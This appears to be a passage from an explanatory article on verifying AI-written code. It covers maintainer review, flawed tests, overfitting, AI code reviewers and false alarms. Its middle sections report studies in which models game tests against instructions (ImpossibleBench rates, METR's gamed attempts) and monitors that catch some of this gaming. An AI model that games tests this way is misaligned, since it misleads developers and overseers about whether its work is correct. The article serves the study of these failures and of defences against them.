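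That 68% is a reason for caution about human oracles. METR used it as the baseline, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Either gap is large, since the models passed the tests on only a little over half of their attempts. METR's summary is that roughly half of the test-passing patches were unfit to merge. Its error margins ignore the uncertainty in the baseline, which is considerable with only 47 human patches.

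The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the issue or contained a bug, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. The tests missed both kinds of defect. A third group had poor code quality, for example because the patch was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Such a patch may work perfectly, but it makes the code harder for people to read and change later, which tests of outputs don't measure.

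The reasons for failure differed between models. Claude 4 Opus passed only slightly more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its failures were more often due only to poor code quality and less often to failed tests. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. When METR counted every patch that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the scores were still only about half of the grader's, which suggests that minor style objections are not the main reason for the gap.

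The Decoder's headline, *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, summarizes the study's figure fairly but is easy to misread. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review. METR thinks better prompts and a chance to respond to feedback would solve many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

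The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers had no automatic checks to run, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The maintainers may also have recognized old human patches from their own projects, which would have favored the humans.

### Tests that reject correct code

Correct code can also fail a test. For example, a test might require `late_fee(-1)` to stop with the exact message "days must be positive". If that message wasn't in the request, a function that charges every fee correctly will fail.

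Models sometimes put the wrong expected answer in a test. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) ran tests that three models, now old, had written for programs from a benchmark with known solutions. Failed assertions made up 64% of the errors they found. Since the programs were supposed to be correct, wrong expected answers are the most likely cause.

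Tests that people have checked can have the same fault. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures progress among the most advanced models. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's two reasons as contamination (models had seen benchmark material in training) and poorly designed tests. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and judged that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

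METR found far fewer bad tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. The two results may be compatible. A bad test makes every model fail, so a sample of problems that models often fail will contain unusually many bad tests. METR's patches came from only three projects and were not selected at random.

The difference matters for METR's main result because METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. METR corrected for the one-in-27 rate and got similar scores. If the true rate is several times higher, maintainers would have accepted more of the models' work than METR assumed, and the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

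Flawed tests do more harm in daily work than on a benchmark, because an agent usually keeps editing until the tests pass. If a test has the wrong answer for day 30, the agent will change a correct `late_fee` function into one that overcharges.

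## What happens when one model writes both the code and the tests?

Suppose an agent takes "after 30 days" to mean "from day 30" and writes `late_fee` with `>=`. Someone then asks it for tests. Mistakes often sit at the limits of a rule, so it sensibly tests the days around the thirtieth:

```python
assert late_fee(29) == 0
assert late_fee(30) == 5
assert late_fee(31) == 5
```

All three tests pass. They cover every branch and kill all five mutants used on the earlier tests. But the test for day 30 would now fail if someone fixed the defect.

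A model can arrive at that middle line by copying the answer from the code, or by going back to the request without looking at the code and misreading the phrase again. Copying can happen because each piece of text a language model produces depends on everything already in the session, so a defective function can influence the tests that follow it.

A model that writes tests without seeing the code can't copy the code's mistakes into them, so hiding the code should help catch slips such as a mistyped sign. It doesn't help when the model misreads a sentence in the specification every time, because the tests then repeat the misreading.

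### Tests written with and without the code in view

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing the code hurts the tests a model writes. They used the same five models as Hamidi and colleagues' study of coverage and mutation scores, with tasks from three benchmarks: HumanEval+ (164 Python problems), MBPP (974 mostly introductory problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder problems that use outside libraries).

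Each model wrote ten solutions per task. The researchers kept only programs that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's own tests. They discarded any that failed more than half of those tests, then picked the remaining program with the fewest failures for each task.

The models then wrote tests for these defective programs. In one condition, a model started a fresh session and saw only the task description. In another, it continued the coding session, which still contained the defective program it had written. A defect counted as detected if at least one test failed on the defective program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the defects, compared with about 14% for tests written in the continued session.

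The researchers also tried putting the code into a fresh prompt. Some of these prompts told the model to reason step by step before writing tests (*chain of thought*), or to question and correct its draft tests (*self-verification*). The table shows how many percentage points each model's detection rate fell, compared with when the model saw only the description.

| Model | Description and code | Chain of thought | Self-verification | Same session as the coding |
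|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Mean | 13.2 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

(The means are simple averages of the five rows. The paper's own summary gives 13.4 for chain of thought and 11.7 for the same session.)

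Neither prompting technique made much difference, except that chain of thought made GPT-4.1-mini clearly worse. When a model could already see the code, adding the description improved results by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

The expected answers in the tests seem to explain why the suites written from the description found more defects, although the researchers didn't grade those answers directly. Size doesn't explain it, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-verification and only 4,374 from the description alone, and the smaller set found more defects. Coverage doesn't either, since it was between about 95% and 99% in nearly every condition. The suites written from the description also often ran fewer of the inputs that would reveal a defect.

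Konstantinou and colleagues also repeated the test writing on MBPP with deliberately weakened task descriptions. Tests written from these descriptions alone still beat tests written from the original description plus the code, by 10.6 to 14.0 points depending on how the description had been weakened. This is somewhat encouraging for teams with sloppy specifications. However, the experiment weakened the description for the tester and apparently left the defective programs unchanged, so it doesn't cover cases like `late_fee`, where the code and tests both come from the same vague sentence.

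### Why the 25% is not a general rate

Even in the better condition, the tests missed three-quarters of the defects. But for each task the researchers had kept only the program whose defects were hardest to detect, so the tests would surely catch a larger share across all the defective programs the models wrote.

The rate also depends heavily on how strict the researchers' filter is. Hamidi and colleagues used a stricter one, and their whole pool of tests detected only 3% to 8% of the defects. The two studies produced their tests differently, so the filter is probably not the only reason for the gap. The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than either percentage, because every condition used the same programs.

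The experiment also doesn't show how many of the remaining misses come from the model misreading the request in both the code and the tests. Even when the model understands the request, its test suite can miss a defect because it never tries the right input or because the model works out the wrong expected answer. Separating these causes would require giving the same descriptions to a different model or a person, which this study did not do.

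The tasks were single functions with short descriptions, and most of the models were small or fairly old. In a large project, the code may contain facts that a tester needs and the request leaves out, so hiding the code from the tester could do more harm than it did here. The loss appeared in all five models, though, whether or not they used built-in reasoning. It probably would not disappear entirely in larger models, but its size there is unknown.

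### Separating the tester from the code

Programmers have long practiced *test-driven development*, in which they write the tests before the code. For a model, the order probably matters less than whether the session contains the code when the model writes the tests. A team that already has code can still open a new session, give the model only the original request, and ask for tests. In a real repository, the team would also have to stop the agent from opening the source file, while telling it enough to write tests that run, such as the function's name and inputs.

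Some test-writing tools undo this separation. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, reviewed 178 publications and found that many systems run each new test and return any errors to the model for repair. These repairs get more tests to run, but their effect on whether the expected answers are correct varies, and the review lists that correctness as an open problem. When buggy code returns 5, a tool that treats every failing test as broken will change a correct `late_fee(30) == 0` to `== 5`. Konstantinou and colleagues avoided this by letting the models repair only tests that did not compile.

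A team can also keep the finished tests from the generator, so that it can't copy the expected answers into the code. This is hard to keep up for long, because an agent has to learn something about a failure to fix it, and each error message reveals part of a test. Hidden tests can also be wrong. If the same model wrote them from the same ambiguous sentence, they may expect 5 on day 30 too.

When a model repeats the same misreading in its code and its tests, the expected results need to come from another source. The easiest source is often the person who made the request. The model could list a few borderline cases with the results it expects, and that person would only have to look at "paid on day 30: $5" to see the mistake. This works for a rule with one boundary, but for a program with thousands of rules, a team needs a larger set of expected results that predates the model's work.

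### An existing test suite: the Bun port

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript and TypeScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand, and it suffered from memory leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. Up to 64 instances of a pre-release Claude model worked at a time, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so this is an employee's account of his company's product.

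The main oracle was Bun's own test suite. It is written in TypeScript and exercises Bun from outside, so it works the same whatever language Bun is written in. On one Linux system it made almost 1.4 million checks in about 60,000 tests. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked by hand that they were running. The Zig code was a second oracle. Two further Claude instances, in separate sessions, reviewed each change for mistakes, and in the translation stage they compared the new file with the Zig original.

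The full suite passed on all six platforms before the merge. By early July, Sumner and his team had found and fixed 19 regressions from the Zig version. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion. Zig runs the contents of that assertion in every build, but Rust removes its counterpart and everything inside it from release builds. As a result, the developers' debug builds worked correctly, but the released program never added the file.

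Another regression came from a placeholder. The translation set the size of a storage block to 64, with a comment deferring the real value to a later phase, where the original had used up to 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A test suite would catch this only if it included a project that large.

Nineteen is small for a translation of this size, but it includes only what people had reported or found while the new version was still a preview. Later checks of a different kind found more. The team now runs a fuzzer on Bun's parsers around the clock, and after 100 billion runs it had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

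Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why the test suite should be good enough to catch the defects in a million new lines when it had missed so many in the old code. Both he and Sumner have an interest in the matter, but Sumner's own figures support Kelley. Version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs that the old suite had not kept out of the last release written in Zig.

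The objection is weaker for a port than for new software, because a port has to behave as the old program did and the suite records much of that behavior. Sumner was relying on a different checker, the Rust compiler, for the memory errors that the suite had missed. However, about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees. The suite also can't establish that the port preserves behavior nobody tested.

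An existing suite also stops being independent once the model starts to maintain it. If a company changes its grace period from 30 days to 45, someone has to rewrite the tests for `late_fee`. *TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,539 tasks of creating, repairing and updating test files in real projects. The best model, GPT-5, had a 42% pass rate and raised the mutation score by an average of 11.7 points. Newer models may well do better. The benchmark accepts a test if it passes on the current code, so a test that asserts defective behavior would get full credit.

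### A trusted implementation: the C compiler

An existing program that does the same job as the new code can supply answers for inputs that no one has tested before. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 Claude agents to write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that after two weeks and just under $20,000 in computing charges, the agents had produced 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

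Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He warns that the checker has to be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem. He used existing compiler test suites and had the agents build well-known open-source programs. When the agents got stuck on the kernel, he used a script that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the script switched some of the new compiler's files to GCC to narrow down the fault. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both of two particular files, so he also had to search for such pairs.

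The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites, but Carlini reports that its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy. For one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, it produced more than 60 kilobytes of code, over the 32-kilobyte limit, so it used GCC for that stage. Toward the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

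The compiler also contained defects that these tests had not revealed. Regehr (2026), whose research group built the random C program generators Csmith and YARPGen, cites a test in which the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. YARPGen works out in advance what each program should print, but with Csmith the tester has to compare the results of two compilers.

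Regehr then ran YARPGen himself, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and gave it to OpenAI's Codex to fix, with GCC and another established compiler as references. After 11 fixes, he found no mistranslations in an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs. He also found none in about 200,000 Csmith programs, although he had used only YARPGen to find the defects. By the $3/n$ rule, each clean run puts the error rate below roughly one in 67,000 for the kind of program that tool generates. Regehr has no doubt that the compiler still has defects that such programs don't trigger.

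The 11 defects resemble the one in `late_fee`. Regehr describes most of them as mistakes one would make by implementing C without reading the standard closely. For example, `-8u` in C means a large positive number (4,294,967,288 on a typical machine), because the `u` rules out negative values, but the compiler could treat it as −8. A model that misunderstood this rule would repeat the mistake in its own tests. The random testers caught such mistakes because their answers came from other people's reading of the standard.

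Both projects had an unusual advantage because decades of work on C and years of work on Bun had already established the right answers. Most new features have no such reference. A reference can also be wrong, and a faithful copy will repeat its mistakes. The Bun port carried over an old error in which the code went one place past the end of a list, and the error surfaced only because the undersized storage block made the program run the faulty code.

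The closest thing to a trusted implementation of `late_fee` is the clerk's past work. The company can run the new function on last year's invoices and compare the results with the fees she charged. If she applied the contract correctly, the two will differ for every customer who paid on day 30.

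## What happens when code is written to pass the tests?

The clerk's invoices are a good check on `late_fee` only if the agent hasn't used them to write the function. Suppose the agent can run three tests, which expect $0 on day 10, $0 on day 30 and $5 on day 45. This function passes all three:

```python
def late_fee(days_unpaid):
    if days_unpaid == 45:
        return 5
    return 0
```

It charges only customers who are exactly 45 days late. A programmer who had never seen the tests would be very unlikely to write it, so passing all three would be fairly good evidence that their code was correct. An agent that edits until the tests pass can end up with such a function much more easily, because the tests give the same results for it as for the correct one.

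### How many passing programs are correct

Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct and $f$ the chance that a wrong attempt passes the tests, and assume that correct attempts always pass. Out of $N$ attempts, $pN$ are correct and pass. Another $(1-p)N$ are wrong, and $(1-p)fN$ of those pass too. The share of passing programs that are correct is therefore

$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)f}$$

If an agent gets a task right 60% of the time and the tests let through 10% of wrong programs, the share of passing programs that are correct is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.04), or 94%. If the agent gets a harder task right 1% of the time and the tests let through 5% of wrong programs, the share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or 17%. The share is lower in the second case, even though the tests are stricter, because there are 99 wrong attempts for every correct one.

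Now let the agent retry the hard kind of task until something passes. Each attempt passes with probability 0.0595, so the chance of having something to submit after $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.9405^k$. For 1,000 such tasks, the expected results are:

| Attempts allowed per task | Submitted | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 707 | 119 | 588 |
| 100 | 998 | 168 | 830 |

Retrying lets the agent submit a program for nearly every task and increases the number of correct programs. But the share of submitted programs that are correct stays at 17%, because a program that passes on the ninetieth attempt is no more likely to be right than one that passes on the first. This assumes the agent learns nothing from its failures. The share rises if error messages help the agent understand the task, which raises $p$, and falls if they mainly help it fit the tests, which raises $f$.

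When tasks vary in difficulty, retries lower the overall share of submitted programs that are correct. Suppose half of 1,000 tasks are easy and half are hard. After one attempt at each task, 87% of the submitted programs are correct. If the agent retries until every task has a passing program, that share drops to 55%, because most of the additional submissions are for hard tasks.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real models. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of two benchmarks, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether those programs were correct. Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the original tests, and for some of them no number of retries could match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. When wrong submissions carried a penalty, the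 best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

The value of $f$ can also be far higher than 5% or 10%. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025), a single test on competition problems let through 86% and 80% of the wrong programs from two small models. Ten tests still let through 60% and 51%. If the tests had caught wrong programs independently, ten would have let through about 23% and 10%. When $f$ is 50%, the share of correct programs in the easy case falls from 94% to 75%.

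Correct attempts don't always pass, either. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) audited one set of automatic checks and found 28 defects, of which 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work. Checks written by AI agents can be much worse at recognizing correct work. On 33 command-line tasks in *Veritas* (2026), such checks accepted the reference solution only 30% to 52% of the time, depending on the agent and counting a missing verdict as a mistake. If correct attempts pass half the time, the two shares fall from 94% and 17% to 88% and 9%.

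### Program repair before language models

Researchers encountered this problem years before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a program repair tool, took a faulty program and a set of tests, then deleted lines or copied them from elsewhere in the program until every test passed. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

Qi, Long and colleagues examined automatically generated patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found a correct patch for only two of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55 supposedly fixed defects, no patch gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error.

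For the other 18 defects, GenProg produced patches that did pass the tests, but it had a correct patch for only two of them. Of the 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, and some introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, slightly better than GenProg.

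They also reran GenProg with tests that exposed its wrong patches, and it produced no patches. In the formula, the better tests had reduced $f$, but $p was too close to zero for GenProg to find a correct patch.

In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues ran GenProg and a similar tool on faulty versions of six small programs from a first-year university course, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* Each program had two independent sets of tests. The tools used one set, and the researchers held back the other. The median patch passed every test the tool had used and 75% of those held back (the means were 69% and 72% for the two tools). If a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to break something else than to improve it. Using more of the available tests during repair reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

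### Overfitting by accident

Code *overfits* when it satisfies the tests used to produce it but not the requirement behind them. This can happen without intent: GenProg had no representation of what any program was for, and deleting code was an easy way to make a failing test pass.

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in two older language models. For each of 449 real issues, both models wrote a patch and a test. Among the patches that passed the model's own test, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's tests. The study didn't separate weak tests from weak patches, so some of these failures may have happened because the model simply misread the issue and repeated the mistake in its test.

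The researchers then showed the models the test and its error messages and let them revise the unsuccessful patches. Claude got another 22 to pass, but 14 of those failed the benchmark's tests. About 78% of the patches that passed at first were correct, compared with 36% of those that passed after revision. The formula would predict this drop if the remaining issues were harder, but fitting the code to the test may also have contributed.

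Larger programs can overfit in another way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests checked the same features in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but on the database task they often wrote separate code for each type of query, and the pieces didn't work together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores tended to grow with program size, though size alone was a poor predictor.

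Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking" whatever its cause. The term usually implies that a system exploits a flaw in its scoring, but most of their cases don't fit. When they sorted the programs by hand, they found few deliberate exploits and many failures to combine features. The hidden tests were also harder, so part of the gap comes from their difficulty. Another study, *Countdown-Code* (2026), warns that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking.

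### How often models game the tests

*Gaming* here means getting a test to pass in a way the instructions forbid. Researchers can't observe a model's intentions, so they need tasks that can be passed only by gaming. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests to contradict the written description. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass broke the instructions.

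GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two expected answers contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed 2.9%. More capable models generally gamed the tests more, but the newer Claude models in the study did so less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where a model can usually pass by solving the task. Some passes may also come from sincere attempts to reconcile a confusing test with the description. But tests do reject correct code in practice, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found dozens of problems where this happens.

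Later models have not stopped gaming tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a higher detected rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the gamed attempts:

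| Treatment of gamed attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It normally counts gamed attempts as failures, which seems right for someone who needs working software. But this may underestimate a model that could have solved some of the tasks without gaming them. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

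### Clearer instructions

Zhong and colleagues tested how the wording of instructions affects gaming. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed 92% of the tasks under looser instructions. When the instructions told it to stop and explain any faulty test, the rate fell to 1%. The rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much smaller on tasks from real repositories, where stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

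Letting the model end the task and ask for human help worked better there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Instructions are easy to add, so these results are a good reason to use them, but a team would have to measure the effect again for each new model.

### Hidden tests and how they wear out

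Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost zero in the same study. It also lowered scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks, because the models lost useful feedback. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored the scores but prevented only gaming that depended on editing the tests.

Hidden tests do less to prevent accidental overfitting. Ahmed and colleagues repeated their revision step without showing the model the test, and in one version told it only whether it had passed. Depending on the version, 57% to 72% of the newly passing patches still failed the benchmark's tests. With only 14 to 18 patches per group, the differences between groups mean little, but hiding the test clearly didn't solve the problem.

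A hidden test set also becomes less useful each time it returns a result. If the tests let through 5% of wrong programs and an agent submits 20 different wrong programs, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, even if the agent learns nothing about the tests. If the agent also sees how many tests passed, it can keep every edit that raises the number and work toward a full score.

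The students who wrote the programs in Smith and colleagues' study had that kind of feedback. They could submit as often as they liked before the deadline and saw only how many hidden tests their program passed. Their final programs overfitted too, and neither repair tool did significantly better. Since no group of students worked with less feedback, the study can't show how much of the overfitting the feedback caused. Zhong and colleagues compared single and repeated submissions, but with visible tests. Repeated submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the gaming rate on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

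Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, recommend withholding the tests and their results until someone has chosen the final program. If the program then fails and the agent tries again, those tests have become part of the search, so the next final check needs new ones.

### Fresh tests

Suppose the 998 programs submitted after up to 100 attempts are run on a new set of tests. If the new tests also let through 5% of the wrong programs, the share of passing programs that are correct rises from 17% to 80%. If they mostly miss the same defects as the first set and let through half of the wrong programs, the share rises only to 29%. Wu and colleagues point out that a new test written by the same model may be based on the same interpretation of the issue as the faulty patch.

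Generating fresh tests for each attempt stops an agent from tuning its code to a fixed set. But an agent that keeps trying until something passes will still submit the same share of wrong programs.

Yang (2017) used newly generated tests to filter out 321 of 427 overfitted patches (75%) from the older repair tools. Like fuzzing, these tests checked only for crashes and memory errors, which a patch often causes when it deletes necessary code. To catch a wrong late fee, a team still needs a new source of correct answers, such as invoices the clerk processes after the agent has finished.

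### Separate checkers for training and deployment

The same problem can begin during training. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for passing automatic checks may learn to exploit whatever the checks miss. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI keep the checks that reward their code-writing model separate from the reviewer they give to users. They worry that a model trained too hard to satisfy one checker could learn habits, such as writing overly cautious code, that would make later review worse.

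This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is weak. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained against the deployed reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure whether a model learns to avoid its own checks.

A developer can also use a separate model to look for gaming directly. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read records of successful gaming, the models recognized 86% to 89% of the cases on short problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. In one case that a monitor missed, the agent had written code that contradicted the task and justified it as a way to keep older settings working.

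## How well do AI reviewers find defects?

A reviewer who reads the code doesn't depend on the tests, and will be suspicious of `if days_unpaid == 45` in a function that charges late fees even if all three tests pass. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and comments on possible defects. How many real defects and false alarms it reports depends a good deal on what it can read besides the change and whether it can run the code.

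### From reading a diff to running the code

The simplest AI reviewers are given only the *diff*, the list of lines that a change adds and removes, perhaps with a title and a little surrounding code. They can detect the odd comparison with 45 from this, but not that `late_fee` requires days counted from the invoice date while the billing code in another file counts them from the end of the service.

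A reviewer with access to the repository can search for every place that calls `late_fee` and compare those calls with the function. It may also find the customer contract, or a comment that promises customers thirty full days.

Some reviewers can also run code. When such a reviewer suspects a defect, it tries to write a small test that fails. Here it could call `late_fee(46)`, get 0, and include that result in its comment. An engineer can check such a report in seconds, and the reviewer can drop suspicions it fails to reproduce. But the reviewer would still need the contract to see that a $5 charge on day 30 is wrong.

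Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code. Given only the diff, it still made many important comments but also many false ones. Training specifically for review improved the results further. OpenAI's earlier CriticGPT (2024) influenced their methods, but they describe it as built for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use.

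### OpenAI's figures from daily use

OpenAI's reviewer, which is meant to withhold comments that aren't worth an engineer's time, comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These figures are at best a rough guide to precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment about something minor or change code that was right, particularly if an agent handles the comments. OpenAI mentions that Codex often helps with these changes.

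We know even less about the 64% of pull requests on which the reviewer made no comment. Some were sound, and others presumably had defects that it missed. OpenAI's recall test doesn't show how many, because it covered only known issues. In that test, the reviewer did worse on Codex's code than on human code, and a larger computing budget mostly reduced false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, but they give no numbers. All of this is OpenAI's account of its own product, though OpenAI does warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

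### Why a good reviewer can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective, and its reviewer flags 80% of the defective changes and 20% of the sound ones. The reviewer flags more sound changes (180) than defective ones (80) because there are nine times as many sound changes. Its precision, the share of flagged changes that are defective, is 80 out of 260, or 31%.

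In general, if a share $d$ of changes is defective, the reviewer has recall $r$, and it raises a false alarm on a share $a$ of sound changes, its precision is

$$\frac{dr}{dr + (1 - d)a}$$

Here is what happens to the example when one number changes at a time:

| Per 1,000 changes | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 defective, 20% false alarms | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 20 defective, 20% false alarms | 16 | 196 | 8% |
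| 100 defective, 5% false alarms | 80 | 45 | 64% |

The middle row is a problem for development pipelines. If the compiler, analysis tools and tests work well, few defects are left when review begins, so a smaller share of the same reviewer's reports are true and the reports are less useful. Using the invented figures from earlier (a true report saves an hour, checking any report takes five minutes, and a false one wastes ten more), the average report saves an engineer about six minutes at 31% precision and wastes almost ten at 8%.

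In the first case, the reviewer is more useful when it doesn't comment on a change than when it does. It doesn't comment on 740 changes, and only 20 of those are defective, so the absence of a comment lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to 2.7%.

### Models that reject correct code

Models have had false-alarm rates above 20% when judging code without running it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models over 700 small programming tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of algorithms with known defects). For each task, the models judged one correct and one defective solution.

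The shortest of three prompts asked only whether the code met the written requirement, yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation. The longest asked for an explanation and a corrected version of any code the model rejected. These are the error rates on HumanEval for the shortest and longest prompts:

| Model | Correct code rejected: shortest | Longest | Defective code accepted: shortest | Longest |
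|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

Asking for a fix made every model stricter. On MBPP, the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. If GPT-4o's HumanEval rates applied to the 1,000 changes above, its precision would be 29% with the short prompt and 13% with the long one. With the long prompt, it would reject all 100 defective changes, but also 659 of the 900 sound ones.

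Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 of these mistaken rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed broadly that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In 14% it invented a requirement, and in 13% it reported a boundary error that didn't exist. For example, a model might reject a correct `late_fee` for using `>` instead of `>=`.

Even a correct rejection can mislead an engineer about the defect. When the models correctly rejected defective HumanEval programs under the longest prompt, their explanations nearly always described the symptom but named the right kind of defect only 44% to 65% of the time. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o graded the explanations. An agent that acts on a wrong diagnosis may well add a second defect.

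Running the code prevented many mistaken rejections. Jin and Chen ran both the rejected program and the model's proposed correction on a set of tests. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the correction either behaved identically or failed. Averaged over the five models, mistaken rejections fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, while acceptance of defective code mostly rose by one or two percentage points, and slightly more on QuixBugs. However, the tests included the benchmarks' own, which already contain right answers. Few teams have such tests for a new feature, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

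The study also used short functions and mostly old models, and it required a verdict on every program, whereas a deployed reviewer can leave a vague doubt unreported. Some rejections may have been reasonable, because a brief description can allow more than one correct program. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how well a current reviewer that can run code would perform, but they are still good reason not to assume that asking a reviewer to explain itself and propose fixes makes it more accurate.

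### Defects that human reviewers had approved

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) is the most informative independent test of 2026. It takes real issues from SWE-bench Verified and traces the lines changed by each fix back to the pull request they came from. AI reviewers are then given that pull request. A reviewer succeeds if at least one of its comments identifies the defect that somebody later reported.

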